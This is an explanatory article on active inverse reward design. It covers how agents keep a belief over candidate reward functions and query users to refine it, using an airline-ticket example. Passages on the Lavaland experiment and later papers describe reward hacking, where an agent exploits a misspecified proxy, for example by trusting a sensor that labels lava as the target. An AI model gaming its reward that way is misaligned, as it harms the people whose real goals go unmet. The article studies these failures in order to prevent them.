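# Active querying of users with discrete sets of candidate reward functions

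## Uncertain reward functions and why an agent would ask

A reward function assigns a number to what an automated agent does, so that a computer can search for the behaviour with the highest total. It is the usual way to specify an agent's task in reinforcement learning and automated planning. People often leave out something that matters or get the balance between two things wrong, and the agent then optimises exactly what they wrote. One remedy is to treat the right reward function as unknown and have the agent ask the user. The agent presents a few candidate reward functions, the user compares the behaviour each one produces and picks the best, and the agent revises its estimate of what the user wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a version of this method, called AIRD, in which the agent selects each set of candidates for the information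 it expects from the user's answer.

### Decision problems and their rewards

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. Apart from the reward, which defines what is good, it consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the agent can take, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The process often also has a horizon, the number of steps before the task ends. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "world model" for a Markov decision process without a reward.

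A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, or gives a probability to each action. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the agent following a policy. A reward function ranks policies by how much reward they collect on average. Planning means computing the best policy, or one close to it. This can take a lot of computation, and it must be repeated for every new reward function.

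Most of the work on this subject uses linear rewards. A designer first chooses some features, which are measurable properties of a trajectory, and the reward is then their weighted sum:

r(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + w₃φ₃(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, φ(ξ) is the list of its feature totals, and w is the list of weights. Mindermann and colleagues illustrate this with a program that buys plane tickets for a user named Alice. Three of the features are the price in dollars, the number of stops, and whether the flight has an overnight leg (a "red-eye"). Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid a red-eye, so her weights are −1, −5 and −3. A $7 nonstop daytime flight scores −7, and a $6 daytime flight with one stop scores −11. Buying a ticket is a single action, so planning here just means choosing the flight with the highest score.

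Those three weights make up the true reward, the function that expresses what Alice wants. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give several reasons why people struggle to state such a function. Decision analysts have long known that turning a preference into a precise number is hard. A full specification needs such a number for every state and action, although using features reduces how many are needed. People may also confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value, since a state can look good merely because it leads to other good states.

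### What trial and error secures

Designers therefore write a reward function, watch what the agent does, and adjust the function. Alice starts with a weight of −1 on price and nothing else, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a weight of −5 on stops, the program picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. She never thinks about overnight flights, because the program has never wrongly picked one.

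Suppose the next search finds two nonstop flights, a red-eye at $6 and a daytime flight at $8. By Alice's true weights, the daytime flight is better, scoring −8 to the red-eye's −9. The program has no weight on overnight legs, so it scores the daytime flight at −8 and the red-eye at −6, and buys the red-eye.

Alice's reward function is a proxy reward, which she judged by the behaviour it produced. The flights she judged it on are the training environment. Many reward functions produce the same behaviour in that environment, and a designer who watches only the behaviour cannot tell them apart. A designer working by trial and error stops at the first of these she finds. This is why, as Mindermann and colleagues put it, the process "only guarantees good behavior in the training environment".

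Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a more drastic case, in which an engineer designs a reward for a robot that must reach a target over dirt paths and grass. Her test terrain contains no lava, so a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would produce the same test runs. In the field the robot meets lava, its terrain classifier returns a meaningless label, and the robot may drive straight in. Designed rewards can also fail in ordinary settings. In a driving example from *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a designed reward caused an autonomous car to crash on a rather empty road with two other vehicles, the kind of scene that simple heuristics rate as easy.

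Designers nonetheless usually arrive at reward functions by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) draws on researchers' accounts of how they designed the rewards in eight publications. In all eight cases, they had tuned the weights or revised the features of a linear reward by hand until the agent's driving satisfied them.

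Booth and colleagues also asked 30 experts to train an agent on a simple task in a small gridworld, where it had to keep itself fed and could eat only when it was not thirsty. 53% of the experts wrote a reward function whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended, and 68% wrote one that suited their learning algorithm or its settings better than it suited the task. Many of them used reward to judge each step separately, although the algorithm maximises the sum over the whole run. The study did not move the agents to new terrain, so it does not measure the loss that Alice suffers. It does show that watching an agent do well is a weak check on its reward function.

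Language models can now do much of this tuning by writing reward code and revising it after each round of training, but the difficulty remains. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such systems on simulated robots. On two walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's reward, and human raters found all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both of them authors, but flailing is easy to recognise as a poor way to walk. In another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

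### Belief, entropy and regret

The alternative is to keep every reward function that fits the evidence and to attach a probability to each. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, define a decision process in which a finite set of candidate functions, with a probability for each, replaces the single reward. Each candidate is a reward hypothesis, and the probabilities together form the agent's belief. When the user answers a question, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

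P(r | answer) ∝ P(answer | r) × P(r)

The more likely a hypothesis made the answer, the more probability it gains. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing each value by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose Alice's ticket program has the correct price weight, −1, but is uncertain about the other two. The weight on stops could be 0, −2, −5 or −10, and the weight on red-eyes 0 or −3. That makes eight hypotheses, each with probability 1/8. The program asks Alice to choose between the $6 red-eye and the $8 daytime flight, and assumes that she picks the better one nine times in ten. She picks the daytime flight. This answer had probability 0.9 under the four hypotheses with a red-eye weight of −3, and 0.1 under the other four. After the update, each of the first four has a probability of 22.5% and each of the others 2.5%.

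Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p summed over the hypotheses, measures in bits how much uncertainty is left in a belief. Eight equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 3 bits, which is the number of correctly answered yes-or-no questions needed to identify one if each question halves the field. Alice's answer reduces the entropy by roughly half a bit, to about 2.47 bits. If she never made mistakes, the same answer would have eliminated four hypotheses and left 2 bits.

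Regret is the true reward lost when the remaining uncertainty leads an agent to follow a plan other than the best one. Computing it requires knowing how the agent should act on its beliefs. Zhang and colleagues use the rule that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, the best policy is the one that is best for the mean of the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. Before the question, the mean weight on red-eyes was −1.5. The program would have scored the red-eye at −7.5 and the daytime flight at −8, and bought the red-eye, giving Alice a regret of 1. After her answer, the mean weight is −2.7 and the red-eye's score falls to −8.7, so the program buys the daytime flight and the regret is zero.

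Most of the remaining 2.47 bits of uncertainty concern the weight on stops, which doesn't affect a choice between two nonstop flights. An agent can therefore be quite uncertain about the true reward and still act perfectly, and a question can be informative without improving any decision the agent faces. Mindermann and colleagues report both measures in their experiments but treat regret in environments new to the agent as the main one.

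### Hypotheses and query options

The method uses two finite collections of reward functions. The reward hypotheses are the functions that might be true. The agent uses them in its calculations, and the user never has to look at them. A discrete query is a short list of proxy rewards that the agent shows the user, who picks the one that leads to the best behaviour. In the main experiments of Mindermann and colleagues, there were a million hypotheses, and each query had five options, which the agent drew from a proxy pool, a sample of 100 functions. Each answer shifted the probabilities of all the hypotheses.

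A query can include a reward function that the agent already has good reason to reject. In one query from the flight example, both reward functions put a weight of zero on stops, although the program has already learned that Alice dislikes them. The query uses these functions because one leads to a cheap red-eye and the other to a more expensive daytime flight, and her choice between those flights helps the program learn how she feels about overnight legs. When Alice picks an option, she is saying that she prefers the behaviour it produces to the behaviour the other option produces, not that its weights match her own.

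The options and the hypotheses can differ in form. In tests by Mindermann and colleagues, every function shown to the user was linear, while the hypotheses also contained terms for interactions between pairs of features. This works because the update depends only on the behaviour that an option produces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already defined the problem with separate sets for the possible true rewards and the proxy rewards that a designer can choose.

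### Where the idea comes from

Decision theorists were asking users carefully chosen questions before anyone applied the idea to reward functions. Preference elicitation is the study of how to learn a person's utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome much as a reward function does. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied it to prenatal testing, where the tests carry a risk of miscarriage and the right choice depends heavily on how a woman weighs that risk against the risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. Doctors commonly recommended testing to every patient over 35. The paper's method instead started from a probability distribution over utility functions, which can be estimated from earlier patients. At each step the program asked the question with the highest value of information for the decision, and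 it stopped once the expected loss from acting on current knowledge fell below a threshold.

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, found that a program that looks only one question ahead assigns no value to asking when no single answer would change the decision, even if two answers together would. He therefore modeled the whole interview as a decision process whose hidden state is the user's utility function. Regan and Boutilier later applied elicitation to the rewards of Markov decision processes, using yes-or-no questions about whether the reward for a given state and action reaches a certain level.

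Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different source of evidence, the reward function a designer has already written. Their inverse reward design (IRD) infers a distribution over the true reward from one proxy reward chosen for a known training environment. Active inverse reward design (AIRD) joins the two lines of work by repeating that inference over a series of small sets of reward functions that the agent selects. Adam Gleave and Rohin Shah presented the work at a workshop on goal specification for reinforcement learning (CHAI, 2018), and a version of the paper appeared online in September 2018.

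In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot also keeps a belief over the weights of a linear reward. It first works out which features a person's demonstrations covered poorly, then asks the person to compare trajectories that differ in those features. In simulation, this beat a standard active method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

### Two scarce resources

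Answering questions takes the user's time and attention, so an agent has reason to stop asking before it has resolved all its uncertainty. Chajewska and colleagues observe that fatigue limits how many questions a person will answer, and that few people would use a tool requiring an interview of several hours. Boutilier explicitly accounts for the effort of answering each question, so a question is worth asking only if its benefit exceeds that effort. Zhang and colleagues allow the robot only one question, and Mindermann and colleagues stop at 20.

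The other scarce resource is computing time while the user waits. To learn anything from a choice between reward functions, the agent has to know what behaviour each one produces, which requires planning for each. Finding a good query means comparing many candidates, which would multiply the planning. Boutilier had already proposed doing the heavy computation offline to allow "fast online response". Mindermann and colleagues compute sample trajectories for every reward function in the proxy pool before the first question, and need no further planning to choose a discrete query or to learn from its answer.

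## Inverse reward design: learning from one chosen reward function

Inverse reward design (IRD) treats the reward function a designer has written as evidence of what she wants, not as the definition of it. How informative that evidence is depends on the environment she was considering when she wrote it. Alice tuned her weights on daytime flights, so they carry information about stops but none about red-eyes. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the IRD paper, compared this to following instructions, where the listener has to consider which circumstances the speaker had in mind.

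### The reward design problem and its inverse

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start with the reward design problem, which Satinder Singh and colleagues had formalised earlier. It has four parts: the true reward, a training environment, a set of proxy rewards the designer can choose from, and a model of how the agent behaves under each proxy. The designer has to find the proxy that leads the agent to earn the most true reward in that environment. Singh and colleagues studied agents with limited abilities, which may do better with a reward function that differs from the real goal. IRD instead treats the designer as limited and able to make mistakes.

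Researchers still use the forward problem. *RDA* (2026) restates it for a system that writes reward functions from a text or video instruction. The system searches for the reward function whose trained policy scores highest for matching the instruction in a given environment. This definition does not constrain the behavior that the same reward function would produce in another environment.

The inverse problem has the same training environment, set of proxies and agent model, but the true reward is unknown. Given the proxy that the designer chose and a set of reward hypotheses, the agent has to work out how probable each hypothesis is. This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent watches someone act and infers their reward function, except that the IRD agent sees a reward function and has to compute the behaviour itself.

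### From a choice to a belief

The central assumption is that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy the more true reward its behaviour earns in the training environment. As a formula:

P(w | θ) = exp(β θ·φ_w) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ_v exp(β θ·φ_v)

Here w is the list of weights in the chosen proxy and θ is the list in a reward hypothesis. The feature expectations φ_w are the average feature totals of the behaviour that w produces in training, so θ·φ_w is the true reward of that behaviour if θ is right. The sum in Z(θ) runs over every proxy v the designer could have chosen, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably she picks a good proxy. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best proxy available.

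Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(θ | w) ∝ exp(β θ·φ_w) / Z(θ) × P(θ)

Suppose Alice can choose only between her two earlier proxies. The price-only proxy buys the $6 flight with a stop, and the proxy she settled on buys the $7 nonstop flight. The ticket program starts with the same eight hypotheses as before. With β = 1, the update for stops is as follows.

| Weight on stops | True reward of $7 nonstop | True reward of $6 one-stop | Probability of Alice's choice | Belief before | Belief after |
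|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | −6 | 26.9% | 25% | 9.0% |
| −2 | −7 | −8 | 73.1% | 25% | 24.5% |
| −5 | −7 | −11 | 98.2% | 25% | 32.9% |
| −10 | −7 | −16 | 99.99% | 25% | 33.5% |

The nonstop flight is worth −7 under every hypothesis, so the numerator never changes. The program learns only from Z(θ), which includes the flight Alice could have had but turned down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a parallel with the study of language. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

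Neither flight has an overnight leg, so the weight on red-eyes is multiplied by zero in every term, and its two possible values each keep a probability of 50%. The program will therefore still buy the red-eye in the next search. Mindermann and colleagues remark that people would also struggle here if all they knew about Alice was that she dislikes layovers.

Like IRD, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the true reward as unknown and the proxy as random, but it assumes that the proxy does not depend on the environment once the true reward is fixed. In IRD it does. For example, Alice added a weight on stops because the program had just picked a flight with a stop.

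The model also assumes that Alice writes for a program that will take her weights literally. Filan asked whether she would write different weights if she knew the program would reinterpret them, and Hadfield-Menell agreed that she might. IRD also leaves out the information in a designer's choice of test environments, which he said is not random and communicates part of what the designer cares about.

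### The expensive constant

Z(θ) has a term for every available proxy, and computing each term requires solving a planning problem to find that proxy's feature expectations. In the ticket example, this means picking the better of two flights. For a robot, it means planning a whole route for every set of weights the designer might have written, and there are infinitely many sets if the weights can take any value. The agent cannot leave Z(θ) out, because its value differs between hypotheses and, in Alice's case, provides all the evidence.

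Bayes' rule has another constant, a sum over the reward hypotheses that makes the final beliefs add up to 1. Statisticians call a problem "doubly intractable" when both constants are hard to compute. Mindermann and colleagues note that the sum over hypotheses requires no further planning, since each hypothesis only assigns a new score to behaviour the agent has already computed. The two constants are easy to confuse. A conference reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mistook the sum over proxies for the sum over hypotheses, worried that the confusion affected the core idea, and raised the score after the authors clarified the section.

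Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two ways to approximate Z(θ). One is to draw N proxies at random, compute a plan for each, and sum over those:

Ẑ(θ) = exp(β θ·φ_θ) + Σ_i exp(β θ·φ_i)

Here φ_i are the feature expectations of the i-th sampled proxy. The extra term at the front uses the behaviour that would result from giving the agent the hypothesis θ itself as its reward. It was included because it worked better in practice, and the ticket example suggests why. Suppose the sample contains a single proxy, which leads the agent to buy the nonstop flight. Without the extra term, Alice's choice would be equally likely under every hypothesis, and the program would learn nothing. With it, the sum for the hypothesis that she does not mind stops also includes the $6 flight, and the probability of that hypothesis falls from 25% to about 15%.

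This extra term differs between versions of the paper. One version prints it as θ·φ_θ, without the exponential. That cannot be right, because for Alice's flights the term would be −6 or −7, which would make the whole sum, and therefore the probabilities, negative. The proceedings version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has the exponential but omits β, so the extra term would be on a different scale from the others whenever β is not 1. The form given above treats every proxy alike and matches the exact definition of Z(θ).

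The alternative is to borrow the constant from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method that assumes people are exponentially more likely to demonstrate a trajectory the more reward it earns. Its constant sums over trajectories ξ and not over proxies:

Z(θ) = (Σ_ξ exp(θ·φ(ξ)))^β

This makes IRD equivalent to learning from imaginary demonstrations. A single demonstration ξ has probability exp(θ·φ(ξ)) divided by the sum of the same exponential over all trajectories. The product of β such probabilities, for demonstrations whose average features are φ_w, is exp(β θ·φ_w) divided by the constant above. The agent works out what the proxy would make it do in training, then learns as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour β times, with a larger β if it trusts her more as a designer.

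At β = 1 both constants give the same answer for Alice, because each of her two proxies leads to one of the two flights. At β = 2 a stop weight of −2 has a probability of about 29% under the exact model and 21% with the borrowed constant. Two imaginary demonstrations and one choice by a more reliable designer shift the belief in the same direction, but by different amounts.

### The Lavaland experiment

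Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD in Lavaland, a grid in which a robot moves in four directions towards a target. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. They measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered a lava cell, and compared robots using IRD with one that took the proxy literally.

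In the simplest of the four variations, the robot has a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava. No behaviour on the training map touches lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect the calculation, just as the weight on red-eyes didn't for Alice. The robot therefore stays as uncertain about that weight as it was at the start.

Another variation models reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way the designer did not intend. The robot has two sensors with three features each, and both identify the terrain correctly on the training map. On the test map, one sensor identifies lava as grass and the other identifies it as the target. Because the sensors agree on the training map, shifting weight between them does not change the robot's behaviour there, so IRD cannot infer which one the designer meant to rely on. A robot that plans cautiously goes to the cell that both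 sensors identify as the target.

The other two variations remove the labels. In each cell, the robot now observes 50 numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that differs by terrain, and none of them stands for lava. The designer wants to score the target +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2. In one version, she fits a linear reward to 1,000 samples of the three terrains she knows. In the other, she trains a classifier that sorts every cell into one of those three types and assigns the scores to its output.

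IRD reduced entries into lava in both the side-effect and reward-hacking tests, and results were similar with raw 50-number observations. The paper presents these results in a bar chart, without percentages. The classifier version was much harder for all the methods. The classifier had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava cell as a target, and the robot's inference started only after the classifier had sorted the terrain, which removed much of the evidence that a cell was unusual.

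The experiments use small simulated worlds, and no one wrote a reward function as part of their normal work. The two variations with labelled features used randomly drawn proxies. A conference reviewer asked for a test on a real task with a reward from a human. The results do support the narrower claim that an agent can detect which parts of a reward function went unused in its training environment, even when no single feature marks the new terrain.

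### Planning for the worst case

Uncertainty about the weight on lava is not enough to keep a robot out of it if the robot maximises expected reward, because such a robot plans only with the mean of its belief. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that it might still drive straight through. Terrain the designer never thought about keeps its average value from the prior, and the robot's belief does not rule out that this terrain could help it reach the gold.

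The Lavaland robots therefore plan for the worst case. The robot draws a set of reward functions θ_i from its belief and picks the trajectory that does best under whichever of them rates it lowest:

ξ* = argmax_ξ min_i θ_i·φ(ξ)

Some of the sampled functions will put a large penalty on lava, so the robot accepts a longer route to avoid it. A more cautious variant takes the minimum reward separately at each step, so the worst case for each cell can come from a different function. This variant was substantially more reliable in preliminary tests. The authors suspect this is because the whole-trajectory version needs a single sampled function that is pessimistic about every type of terrain at once.

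Adding a fixed amount to the features of every trajectory leaves the IRD belief unchanged, because the same factor appears in the numerator and denominator and cancels. A designer's choice therefore shows only how good one behaviour is relative to another, not where zero reward lies. The unknown zero point can change the plan under worst-case planning, but not when maximising expected reward.

In the earlier example of Alice's next search, the options are a $6 red-eye and an $8 daytime flight, and the weight on red-eyes is either 0 or −3. For each flight, we can measure the reward relative to a reference option under both weights and keep the lower value.

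| Reference option | Worst case for the red-eye | Worst case for the daytime flight | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying nothing | −9 | −8 | Daytime |
| The $6 red-eye | 0 | −2 | Red-eye |
| The $8 daytime flight | −1 | 0 | Daytime |

The beliefs are the same in every row, and the purchase changes only because the reference does. Hadfield-Menell ran into this problem in practice. He told Filan that his first risk-averse planner "totally failed", and that it took him a long time to discover that arbitrary constants in the inferred reward functions determined which one counted as the worst.

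The reference is in effect the agent's fallback when it is very uncertain, and somebody has to choose it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references. An unsure robot tends to stay where it is if the reference is the starting state, and tries to do something like what it did in training if the reference is the feature expectations from training. The third option compares each trajectory with all the other available trajectories. The training feature expectations worked best. They attribute this to the similarity of the maps, which meant a robot could usually find a familiar kind of route around the lava. They made this comparison on the side-effect and reward-hacking tasks before running the main experiment, so the planner had already been fitted to two of the four variations on which they report results.

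Filan raised the standard objection to planning for the worst case, which is that a rational agent maximises expected utility. If unfamiliar things are more often disastrous than wonderful, the agent's prior should reflect that, and the agent would then be cautious without any special rule. Hadfield-Menell accepted that he had used a bell-shaped prior for convenience and that a better one would allow for rare catastrophes. He defended risk aversion as a way to account for them without specifying exactly how likely each kind of failure is. This defence is reasonable for a robot near lava, but weaker for a ticket program, where the worst outcome is an unpleasant night and the cautious choice costs Alice two dollars every time.

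Later work on reward hacking uses the same ideas without inferring what a designer meant. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers all reward functions that have a fixed correlation with the proxy, measured on the behaviour of a reference policy, and trains a policy to do well under the worst of them. It also sets the proxy's average under the reference policy to zero, which fixes the zero point that the Lavaland planner had to choose. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) still trains the agent on the proxy but weakens the updates where the proxy is likely to be wrong.

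### The case for asking

A cautious robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid lava, but it will also avoid what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe as "a giant pot of gold". No planning rule can make it avoid the lava without also avoiding the gold, because the designer's choice of reward function gives the robot no information about either.

More evidence from the designer can remove this uncertainty. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each of several training environments, so she doesn't have to find one that works in all of them. The method assumes that each proxy depends only on the true reward and its own environment, so the agent can apply the IRD observation model to each proxy and multiply the resulting probabilities. If Alice also wrote a reward function for a search in which the cheapest nonstop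 flight was a red-eye, the program would learn what it needed, but someone would first have to think of including such a search.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the key next step to be using the IRD belief for follow-up queries to the designer. The belief shows which weights are uncertain, so an agent could use it to decide what to ask. In Alice's case, the useful comparison is between a $6 red-eye and an $8 daytime flight, and the original training environment allows it if it contains both flights alongside the $7 nonstop one. But Alice would never choose a reward function that buys either of them if she could choose one that buys the $7 flight, so the flight query by Mindermann and colleagues leaves out the reward function that buys the $7 flight.

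## Small queries: what an answer teaches and how the next query is chosen

In active inverse reward design, the agent chooses which reward functions to offer Alice, so it can leave out her favourite. Each discrete query is a small reward design problem. The agent updates its belief based on her answer and uses that belief to choose the next query.

### One round

Take a search with three flights in which, unlike before, the nonstop flight is a red-eye.

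| Flight | Price | Stops | Red-eye | True reward if a red-eye costs Alice nothing | True reward if it costs her $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $7 | 0 | Yes | −7 | −10 |
| B | $6 | 1 | Yes | −11 | −14 |
| C | $8 | 1 | No | −13 | −13 |

The ticket program already has the right weights for price (−1) and stops (−5). At the start, it assigns 50% probability to each of two possibilities: avoiding a red-eye is worth nothing to Alice, or it is worth $3. It can offer her three proxy rewards, with weights listed in the order price, stops, red-eye. The program buys flight A under (−1, −5, 0), B under (−1, 0, 0) and C under (−1, 0, −3). The last two proxies ignore stops, but only the flights bought matter here.

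Suppose the program chooses the query {B, C}, meaning the two proxies that buy those flights. It shows Alice both purchases and she says which she would rather have. She never has to read the weights, so the features could be quantities that mean nothing to her. The program then applies the choice model of inverse reward design to the two options:

P(w | θ, Q) = exp(β θ·φ_w) / Σ_{v in Q} exp(β θ·φ_v)

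The symbols are the same as in the IRD formula, and Q is the query. φ_w is the price, stops and red-eye status of the flight the agent buys under proxy w. The only change from ordinary IRD is that the sum covers just the members of Q. The example uses β = 0.5, the value Mindermann and colleagues use for both their simulated user and the agent's model of that user.

If a red-eye costs Alice $3, flight C is better than B by $1 and she picks it with probability 62.2%. If it costs her nothing, C is worse by $2 and the probability is 26.9%. If she chooses C, the program's belief in the $3 penalty therefore rises from 50% to 0.622 / (0.622 + 0.269) = 69.8%. If she chooses B, it falls to 34.1%. The next round starts from the new belief. If Alice then chose C from the same pair again, the belief would reach 84.3%, and if she chose B after first choosing C, it would fall to 54.4%. This arithmetic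 assumes her mistakes are independent across rounds.

When the program offers all three flights instead, Alice picks A with a probability of 84.4% if she has no red-eye penalty and 73.6% if her penalty is $3. A choice of A therefore moves the belief in the penalty from 50% to 46.6%. This change is small, and it is in the wrong direction if Alice does mind red-eyes. It occurs only because the penalty narrows A's lead over C from six dollars to three, which makes her a little less likely to pick A. A choice of B would also move the belief to 46.6%, because A and B are both red-eyes and the penalty lowers both equally. Only a choice of C would change the belief much, raising it to 79.6%, but the program expects that answer about one time in ten.

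Summing over a short list also removes the main computational difficulty of IRD, since the agent needs plans only for the options on the list. The model is more accurate too, because the set of options is known. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes many kinds of human feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options, and distinguishes explicit sets from implicit ones. Ordinary IRD depends on an implicit set, because nobody knows which reward functions a designer considered before settling on one. In AIRD the set is explicit, since Alice has seen every option and the program has a record of the ones she rejected.

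### What the best option hides

Flight A is the best flight under both hypotheses, so a perfectly rational Alice, with a very large β, would always choose it from the full list, and the program would learn nothing. The hypotheses differ only in how she ranks the other two flights. She prefers B to C if red-eyes cost her nothing, and C to B if they cost her $3. The program has to take A off the list to see which of the two she prefers.

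In one version of their paper, Mindermann and colleagues use a supermarket robot to show that a small query can reveal a preference that a choice from the full range does not. If Alice can choose any product in the shop, she picks carrots, and the robot learns only that they are her favourite. If she must choose between eggs, with two units of fat, and cake, with one unit of fat and one of the additive maltodextrin, she picks eggs, which shows that she considers the additive worse than fat. This matters later, when another shop sells an energy bar that combines maltodextrin with the vitamin she likes in carrots.

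In general, a single choice from N proxies has N possible outcomes. A series of choices between pairs can reveal the user's complete ordering of the proxies, which has N! (the product of all whole numbers up to N) possibilities. That is 3 outcomes against 6 for three flights, and 100 against a number with 158 digits for 100 proxies.

A choice among N options conveys at most log₂ N bits. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves this limit for the related case of selecting one of several training runs. A choice between two options therefore gives at most 1 bit, a choice among five gives 2.3 bits, and a choice among 100 gives only 6.6 bits. The agent needs 19.9 bits to single out one of the million equally likely hypotheses in the main AIRD experiments. A single choice from 100 proxies cannot supply that much, even if the designer answers perfectly, but nine perfect answers to five-option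 queries could in principle, if the training environment offers behaviours that distinguish all the hypotheses.

When rewards are linear, n! overstates how much there is to learn. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, study objects described by d numerical features and a person whose ranking depends on those features in a simple way, which includes linear rewards. The number of possible rankings of n objects then grows roughly as n to the power 2d. With Alice's three features and 100 flights, their formula gives about 19 billion rankings. Telling that many apart takes at least 35 pairwise answers, compared with 525 for all 100! orderings. They also prove that an algorithm that skips every comparison whose answer already follows from earlier ones needs, on average, a number of answers proportional to d log n, whereas choosing pairs at random requires asking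 about almost every pair before the ranking is certain.

Mindermann and colleagues make their argument for a perfectly rational designer, and it changes when the designer makes mistakes. If the two possible penalties were $3 and $5, a flawless Alice would choose C over B and rank all three flights the same way under both, so no comparison among them could tell the penalties apart. An Alice with β = 0.5 would choose C over B 62% of the time with the $3 penalty and 82% of the time with the $5 penalty. She makes fewer mistakes when her preference is stronger, so how often she makes them indicates how strong it is. The program can use this information only if its value of β is right.

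The program could also have kept A on the list and asked for more than the favourite. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, a paper on teaching robots, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) ask people to rank all K options, so a single query has K! possible answers. They model the ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, and so on. Under this model, Alice's full ranking of the three flights would give 0.108 bits of information on average, more than any single choice from the same flights. Most of that information comes from the second pick, where she usually decides between B and C. However, ranking is more work for her in each round.

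### Expected information gain

To choose among possible queries, the agent needs to predict how useful an answer will be before it hears one. AIRD uses the expected information gain:

Gain(Q) = H(answer | Q) − Σ_θ P(θ) H(answer | Q, θ)

The first term is the entropy of the agent's prediction, or how unsure it is about what Alice will say. The second is the answer noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the true reward, averaged over the hypotheses. The difference is the part of the agent's uncertainty about the answer that comes from not knowing what Alice wants. For the three flights, in bits and with each figure rounded separately:

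| Query | Uncertainty about the answer | Expected answer noise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| {B, C} | 0.991 | 0.898 | 0.093 |
| {A, C} | 0.515 | 0.480 | 0.034 |
| {A, B, C} | 0.952 | 0.921 | 0.031 |
| {A, B} | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0 |

The best query contains the two flights that Alice likes least. Adding A to it cuts the gain by two thirds, because she would choose A most of the time whatever she thinks of red-eyes.

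The gain equals the average drop in the entropy of the belief. The program starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the penalty. After {B, C}, it has 0.883 bits left if Alice chooses C and 0.925 if she chooses B. The average is 0.907, a drop of 0.093. Mindermann and colleagues take the criterion from Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011). *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* explains why the version in terms of answers is easier to compute. The direct version requires a new belief for every possible answer to every candidate question, and the entropy of a belief is hard to estimate from samples without bias. The entropy of an answer is easier to estimate because an answer has only a few possible values. The AIRD experiments average the answer probabilities over 5,000 hypotheses drawn from the current belief, and Mindermann and colleagues report that far fewer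 would have been enough.

Without the second term, the agent would look for questions whose answers it cannot predict, and an answer is hardest to predict when it is a coin toss. The agent would rank {A, B} above {A, C}, although Alice's answer to {A, B} has nothing to do with red-eyes. Worse, a pair of proxies that both lead the agent to buy flight B would have an uncertainty of exactly 1 bit, higher than the 0.991 bits of {B, C}, even though Alice would be choosing between two identical purchases. Such pairs are common, because many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour.

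Other methods did have this flaw. One popular approach chose the question expected to remove the most probability from the space of hypotheses. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a list of identical options gets the highest possible score under this rule. The rule had worked in practice only because the optimisers got stuck on questions that scored worse but were more useful. In a less extreme example from the paper, a robot knows only that the user's preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second, and asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would halve the range, but people cannot see the difference between the two speeds.

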